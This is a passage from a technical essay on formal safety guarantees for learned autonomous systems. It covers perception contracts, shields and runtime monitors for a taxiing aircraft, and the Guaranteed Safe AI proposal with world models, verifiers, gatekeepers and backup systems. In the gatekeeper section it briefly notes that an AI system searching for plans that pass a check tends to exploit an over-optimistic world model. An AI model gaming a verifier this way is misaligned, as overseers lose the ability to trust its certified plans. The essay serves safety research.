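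The guarantee also depends on M1, and the published model of the aircraft is very coarse. An aircraft that is 10 degrees off course counts as "heading straight", and in the model it can continue forever without drifting. A real aircraft on that course would leave the taxiway after about 46 metres. The proof shows that the model is safe under the assumption, but the proof covers the real aircraft only if the model includes everything the aircraft can do.

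Other researchers have tried to analyze M2 itself rigorously. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model how the image changes with the vehicle's state to compute bounds on where the vehicle can go. Their guarantee is sound for the geometric disturbances they model, but an engineer has to describe the camera's view mathematically, which the taxiing study avoids. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an abstraction of perception from sample runs, proves a probabilistic guarantee for it, and then checks whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

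### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues took a related approach before the taxiing study, in a 2021 preprint, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, and a 2022 article. For each true state, they define a set of acceptable estimates. They learn the set's centre from the network's behaviour, then choose its size and shape so that the vehicle stays safe for every estimate in the set, which they check with a program verifier. They then measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside the set.

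Researchers now call such a set-valued function a perception contract. It has the same form as the local specifications. In both cases, the proof covers the controller and the vehicle, but the network is only tested. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* criticises the approach for this reason, although it does not prove its own network correct either and relies on the monitor instead.

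The contract of Hsieh and colleagues is a set around the network's typical estimates, so it excludes distant estimates even if they are harmless. The weakest assumption allows any estimate that leads to a safe command, which includes all nine when the aircraft is on the line and heading straight. But Hsieh and colleagues fit their contract to a real network, so that network is more likely to satisfy it. Their method also works with continuous measurements, without dividing them into a few intervals. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts of this kind to automated landing.

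### Shielding

A shield is a runtime filter that blocks unsafe actions. Researchers use shields with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. The taxiing monitor is similar, but it checks the network's estimates instead of the controller's commands. According to the 2023 study, checking the estimates can prevent errors earlier.

For the taxiing model, the timing advantage is small. The controller's response depends only on the latest estimate, so a shield with the same seven states could block exactly the same runs by checking commands. The main benefit of an assumption about estimates is that engineers can also use it to test the network.

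Most shields use the vehicle's true state to determine what is safe, so they have the same difficulty as a monitor when that state is uncertain. Scarbro, Mangal and their co-authors, including Păsăreanu on the 2025 paper, have studied this problem on versions of the taxiing task.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the network's single estimate with a set of estimates. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability if the new images resemble those used for calibration. The shield allows a command only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. If no command meets this condition, the vehicle is stuck.

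The experiment simulated a robot on a taxiway, with 15 possible states and some randomness in the steering. Compared with a shield that relies on the network's single estimate, the new shield generally reduced failures. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

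Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for whole runs only when perception is perfect. If each allowed command has a risk of at most λ, and the vehicle starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%. They leave the question open for imperfect perception. One difficulty is that the shield changes which states the vehicle visits, so the calibration images may no longer be representative.

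*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates do not depend on how often the vehicle visits that state. Since the data are limited, each rate is an interval instead of a single number. The shield tracks every probability distribution over true states that is consistent with these intervals and the history so far. It allows a command only if the command is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β under all of these distributions.

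The next table shows their results for TaxiNet over 20 steps, with each shield set to minimise failures. In the adversarial test, they chose whichever error rates within the intervals caused the most failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Failed, adversarial | Stuck, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consistent distributions | 25.5% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |
| A sample of these distributions | 26.5% | 26.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
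| One distribution, from average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% | 14.0% |

A shield that used only the latest estimate reduced failures to 8.5%, but it got stuck in all the other runs. Scarbro and Mangal also tried an older kind of shield, which ignores probabilities and considers every possible state. It found no safe way to operate and blocked almost every run from the first step. The 2023 monitor also requires that no possible state lead to a failure, but this is workable because its model leaves only one possible state.

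The best shield in the table completed only about half the runs, and its formal guarantee is weaker still. For these models, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β^H, and it applies only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. With β = 0.95, the highest value tested, the guaranteed probability is 36% for 20 steps.

### Correcting the estimate

A monitor could replace a dangerous estimate with a safer one instead of stopping the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this with perception contracts. A contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true state, but during operation only the estimate is known. The method therefore reverses the contract to find the true states that could have produced the estimate. If some of these states are dangerous, the controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. For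 example, a car that might be 20 or 40 metres behind another vehicle brakes as if the distance were 20 metres.

This keeps the vehicle running but gives up the strong guarantee. Miao and colleagues learn the reversed contract from data with another neural network, so the set may not contain the true state. They tested the method in simulation on cars that use cameras to stay in lane and keep their distance, in various weather. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction made 33 safe and increased the average completion time by 2.8%. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to reversed contracts that did not fully match the perception system's behaviour.

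## Could an inferred assumption state what a world model must guarantee?

The taxiing study modelled everything except the perception network. For an AI system that acts in the open world, the world itself is the hard part to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes modelling it anyway and proving safety relative to the model. This proof has the same two parts as an assume-guarantee proof, so a weakest assumption might specify what the model has to get right.

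### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

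They argue that safety-critical AI systems need such a guarantee because tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out.

For every state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set leaves open which odds apply, whereas a single distribution expresses known odds, as for a throw of dice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets for people, who are hard to predict. The model lists the ways a person might behave, and the verifier checks the specification for each of them.

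They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
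| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A model is a sound abstraction if it has a counterpart for everything the physical system can do. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help write the models, for example as programs that people can read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and adds that they "remain challenging to construct".

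### The world model as an assumption

Let M be the AI system, E the real world, W the world model and P the specification, which we take for now to be an ordinary safety property. The two-premise rule then reads:

1. ⟨W⟩ M ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ E ⟨W⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M || E ⟨P⟩

Premise 1 is the verifier's task. Premise 2 corresponds to a requirement in the definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, that the model cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximate them. Their proposal does not include this mapping, the conditions below or the vehicle example, which are derived here from the definitions in earlier sections.

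Let A_w be the weakest assumption of M for P over an interface Σ, and restrict all traces to Σ. Then:

- Premise 1 holds exactly when L(W) ⊆ L(A_w).
- Premise 2 holds exactly when L(E) ⊆ L(W).
- The real system is safe exactly when L(E) ⊆ L(A_w).

A model that covers all real behaviour therefore supports a proof exactly when its traces lie within A_w. But the last condition does not involve W, so the system remains safe even if the world does things that the model excludes, as long as A_w allows them.

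The world model W can omit a trace that occurs or include one that never does. Either error matters only if A_w forbids the trace. Omitting a forbidden trace that occurs may cause the verifier to miss a real accident, and including one that never occurs can cause a false alarm. So W gives the right verdict whenever it agrees with the world about the traces that A_w forbids, even if it wrongly omits or includes others.

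But if W leaves out real behaviour, premise 2 is false and the proof can no longer rely on W. Someone then has to show directly that the world satisfies A_w. So in principle, A_w states what we need to know about the world.

### A vehicle that slips

A vehicle is 4 cells from an obstacle. Its controller advances as long as the distance is at least 3 and then stops. Each advance covers 1 cell plus a slip of 0, 1 or 2 cells, depending on the road. Distance 0 is a crash. There are five possible runs:

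| Slips | Distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | stops |
| 0, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | stops |
| 0, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | crashes |
| 1 | 4, 2 | stops |
| 2 | 4, 1 | stops |

The weakest assumption over the three slips forbids only a slip of 0 followed by a slip of 2. A large slip at the start is safe because it brings the vehicle close enough to make it stop.

Suppose the world model limits every slip to 1. All its traces lie within A_w, so premise 1 holds and the model is a sufficient assumption, but it is not the weakest because it excludes a first slip of 2. On a road with ice under the first cells and dry asphalt after them, the first slip can be 2, so the model is false, but the vehicle is still safe. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, the early slip is a tolerated deviation from the model.

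Now suppose that each slip is really 0 or 2, independently and with equal probability. A model in which the slip is always 1 has the right average. It predicts that the vehicle will stop at distance 2, but the real vehicle crashes in a quarter of all runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish the safety of a world model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends measuring this kind of failure by counting the executions that a model predicts to be safe but that turn out to be unsafe.

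A controller that advances only at distance 4 or more removes the problem. The vehicle advances once and stops at distance 3, 2 or 1. Every sequence of slips is safe, so A_w allows them all and the proof needs no assumption about the road. This is level 5 on the scale above. But after a first slip of 0, the vehicle stops at distance 3, where the original controller would usually have got closer.

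### Value-equivalent models

Researchers in reinforcement learning have asked a similar question about models used for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with limited capacity should aim for a model that gives the right answers in the calculations it will be used for, rather than try to predict everything.

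The calculation in question is the Bellman update. Take a policy π, which chooses actions, and a function v, which gives every state a number. The update of v at a state s is the expected value of

r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)

where a is the action that π chooses, r the reward, s′ the next state and γ a discount factor below 1. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, a planning system that learns its own model.

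Let v be the distance to the obstacle for the vehicle whose slips are 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose that the model where the slip is always 1 gives the same rewards as reality. Each advance shortens the expected distance by 2 in both, so the two are value equivalent for v, although the vehicle can crash in only one of them.

To detect the difference, we need a function sensitive to crashes. Let c be 1 at distance 0 and 0 elsewhere. At distance 3, the expected next value of c is 1/2 in reality and 0 in the average model, so the two are no longer equivalent. Let c₁ be the probability of a crash within one further advance. Any model that agrees with reality on both c and c₁ gives the correct crash probability of 1/4. It may still be wrong about whether a nonzero first slip leaves the vehicle at distance 2 or 1, a distinction that A_w does not make either.

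Value equivalence compares averages, so it suits limits on the probability of harm, whereas A_w separates possible traces from forbidden ones.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the perfect model is left. The set of acceptable world models shrinks in a similar way, because a model that serves several policies and properties must agree with the world about every trace that at least one of the weakest assumptions forbids. If every trace is harmful for some policy and some property, no error is tolerable. Allowing a model to be wrong about some traces is therefore most useful for a narrow system with a fixed policy, and of little use for a general-purpose agent.

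They also prove that the model with the best statistical fit may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model is available. If the models are too simple to capture everything, the best-fitting one may predict frequent events well but get rare events that matter wrong.

These results weaken one argument for the feasibility of world models. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity could reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a planner's model only needs to be accurate for the planner's own objective. A delivery robot can plan efficient routes with a model that predicts arrival times well and ignores near misses. The argument makes it plausible that some agent can predict the world well enough to plan, but its model may not cover harm, and people may not be able to audit it.

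### When the policy changes

Any change to M can change A_w. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, because the model's training data did not include the forklifts there. This error was harmless while the robot stayed in the corridor, but it becomes dangerous when the robot's new policy takes the shortcut.

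Delgrange describes the abstraction as a "contract" between the learned model and the true environment, which the agent has to keep recalibrating. Existing estimates of a model's error often assume fixed data or a fully explored world, and a robot that takes new routes violates both assumptions. A stricter method keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. According to Delgrange, this method needs extensive data and does not yet scale to general settings.

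As in reactive synthesis, there may be no single weakest assumption if the policy does not exist yet. One way around both problems is to analyse one plan at a time. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, points out in her defence of it, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a guarantee can cover a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, adds in a comment that nobody has to verify the AI system itself. The system submits a plan with a proof, and a simple "gatekeeper" checks the proof before the plan takes effect.

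M is then the plan, which may be simple enough for a weakest-precondition calculation. The calculation could return a condition that an expert can judge, such as "no slip of 2 straight after a slip of 0". But an AI system that searches for plans that pass the check will tend to find ones for which the world model is too optimistic. If the gatekeeper uses one fixed model, that model has to be right for every plan the system might submit.

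### Harm outside the interface

The cautious vehicle needs no assumption about slips of 0, 1 or 2. A slip of 3 would still take it from distance 4 into the obstacle, and a child might step into the road. An assumption over Σ cannot refer to either event.

If the models of M and P include the event but Σ does not, the assumption becomes stricter but remains sufficient, as with any reduced alphabet. If the event is missing from the models, the proof does not cover it, and nothing in the result shows the gap.

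A dispute about DNA synthesis shows how hard it is to choose the boundary. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a proof might require simulating entire human bodies, with their 36 trillion cells.

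Defenders reply that the proposal addresses a narrower question. Omohundro would have a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, so the proof only has to show that the machine produces nothing else. This makes the proof much easier and leaves the assumption about biology to the board. Ammann suggests comparing every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, since the virus cannot infect anyone if no pair could help it enter a cell.

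Her condition is meant to be sufficient, but it is stricter than necessary because, as she acknowledges, it would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, so the specification would need further conditions. For example, a sequence that codes for a toxin can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell.

### Actions that the world cannot refuse

The physical world cannot refuse an AI system's actions, just as the camera in the taxiing study could not refuse the aircraft's true state.

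Suppose a faulty controller also advances at distance 1, so that the vehicle crashes however much it slips. The 2002 construction would return an assumption that allows the vehicle to reach distance 1, provided that no slip of any size then occurs. An environment can satisfy this assumption only by never responding to the advance, which no road can do.

If the world must respond, the algorithm has to propagate errors further back. It marks a state as an error if the AI system can take an action that leads to an error state, or if every possible response of the world leads to one. In the example, the assumption then forbids the slips that bring the vehicle to distance 1, namely a first slip of 2 and a slip of 1 after a slip of 0. If the algorithm marks the initial state as an error, no real environment is safe and the AI system has to change.

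The world model, like any environment model, must also respond to every action that the real environment cannot refuse. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition mostly ensures this by requiring a set of distributions for every state and action, but it does not state that the set must be nonempty. An empty set would have the same effect as "assume false" in a program, since the model would have no next state in which anything could go wrong.

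### Testing and monitoring the physical world

Premise 2 is a theorem only if E is a mathematical object. For the physical world, it is an empirical claim. Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

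Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A weakest assumption would make those beliefs more specific. For the vehicle, it narrows the question from whether the road model is accurate to what could cause a slip of 2 immediately after a slip of 0. That question is a good starting point for threat modelling, so the two approaches are compatible here.

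A more ambitious reply, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws of physics completely describe everyday phenomena, so a formal basis for world models already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

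Tests can support premise 2, but only for the conditions under which they are run. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a problem. If other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, that record no longer applies.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* presents a method that accounts for new conditions. The method uses data to estimate an interval for each probability in the model, and a model checker computes the worst failure rate over all values in the intervals. The method then uses data from a new environment to compute the probability that that environment's true probabilities also lie in the intervals.

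For the vehicle, suppose the model allows slips of 2 with a probability of up to 0.02, in which case at most 2% of runs end in a crash. On a new road, 3 of 500 advances have a slip of 2. If we start by treating all probabilities of such a slip as equally likely, we can be about 99% sure that the new road is within the limit, and therefore that at most 2% of runs on it end in a crash. This assumes that the 500 advances are typical of those to come.

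Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check during operation whether the world model still holds, and a backup system that takes over if it does not. For the vehicle, a monitor based on A_w, of the kind that Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested, would be useless because it raises the alarm when a slip of 2 follows a slip of 0, and by then the vehicle has crashed. A monitor based on "no slip above 1" raises the alarm no sooner in this run, and it also raises the alarm after a first slip of 2, when the vehicle has already stopped safely. Nothing can block a slip, whereas the taxiing monitor could block an estimate before the controller acted on it.

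The backup therefore has to take over while it can still succeed. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps. At distance 4, the vehicle can still stop after any slip. At distance 3, one slip would leave it unable to stop, so the backup stops it there. The resulting system behaves exactly like the cautious controller.

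Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but says, in a comment on Ammann's post, that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. He overlooks that a proof of premise 1 is a guarantee only if premise 2 holds, which monitoring helps to check. But he is right that "guaranteed" suggests more than a conditional guarantee.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Most guarantees about the real world will be probabilistic. If the vehicle is allowed to crash in at most 1% of runs, its weakest assumption is that a slip of 0 followed by a slip of 2 has a probability of at most 0.01. The condition is this simple because the vehicle makes no random choices. If an AI system chooses at random and others can discover its choices, then, as with the transmitter and the jammer, no condition on the probabilities of traces is the weakest.

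According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%.

This bound treats every error as fatal. Suppose the vehicle's model limits slips to 1, but a slip of 2 occurs with probability 0.01 and a slip of 0 with probability 0.5. Over two steps, the rule guarantees safety with probability 0.98. A_w shows that only one of the errors is harmful, so the actual probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the vehicle is safe with probability 0.995. Over long periods, separating harmless errors from harmful ones could make a much larger difference, but only if A_w can be computed.

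### Computation at realistic scale

Computing A_w requires a model of M. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a network with a few billion parameters far too large for formal verification. Omohundro agrees that the available techniques are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. He therefore proposes verifying plans at a gatekeeper.

A description of the world can be large even when the plan is short, so using small components is not enough to solve the problem. With only two measurements, the construction in the taxiing study still slowed sharply as the intervals became finer. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system checking its own meaning-related properties are NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and solvers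 handle many NP-complete problems that arise in practice, but that does not guarantee they will handle a new one.

A sufficient assumption is usually easier to compute than the weakest one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes two ways to prove properties of complex models. The first replaces the model with a finite one whose error has a known limit, and tightens the property to compensate. For instance, if the finite model is accurate to half a metre, proving that the simulated vehicle always stays more than half a metre from the obstacle rules out a collision. The second searches for a function whose existence proves the property without listing states, much like a Lyapunov function in control engineering. Both start from a mathematical model, so they help with premise 1 but do not establish premise 2.

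### World models with proofs

The closest working examples come from small artificial worlds. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent explores puzzle environments similar to those in the ARC benchmark, learns explicit rules and uses them as premises for proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. It can prove that a goal is reachable or impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. The proofs are correct relative to the learned rules, which the agent tests by interacting with the environment. If a prediction fails, the researchers can trace the failure to a particular rule.

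This is a small example of the division between the two premises. However, the environments have discrete actions and immediate, visible feedback, so a wrong rule soon becomes apparent. The system has not yet been tested on worlds with randomness, delayed effects or more complex hidden states, where a wrong rule can go unnoticed for a long time.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses readable programs as world models. People can check such a program for consistency, which is hard to do with a neural network. Consistency is a property of W alone, so a consistent program can still describe the wrong world. According to the paper, running a world is safe "only if the worlds do not lie". Most current world models are not programs, and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* reports that the predictions of generative models are still difficult to verify at scale.

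Critics and defenders disagree mainly about how far such methods will extend. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and finds it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of the world are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct an overapproximation of human psychology. A third replies that the proposal was then less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it.

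Ammann's claims are narrower than the ones her critics attack. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This narrower scope makes the approach more credible but leaves out some of the situations in which people worry most about advanced AI.

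The largest test so far is the Safeguarded AI programme, which ARIA, a British public research agency, launched in 2024 under Dalrymple. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the original aim was to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA later cancelled a planned team that would have developed the necessary machine-learning capabilities, and expanded its work on the programme's underlying tools instead. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple says he expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without the team.

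According to a later update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the main focus of the applications has moved from physical systems to cybersecurity. Weakest assumptions are easier to apply there, because much of a program's environment consists of other programs, for which premise 2 can be proved. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers have formally verified in full. But software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
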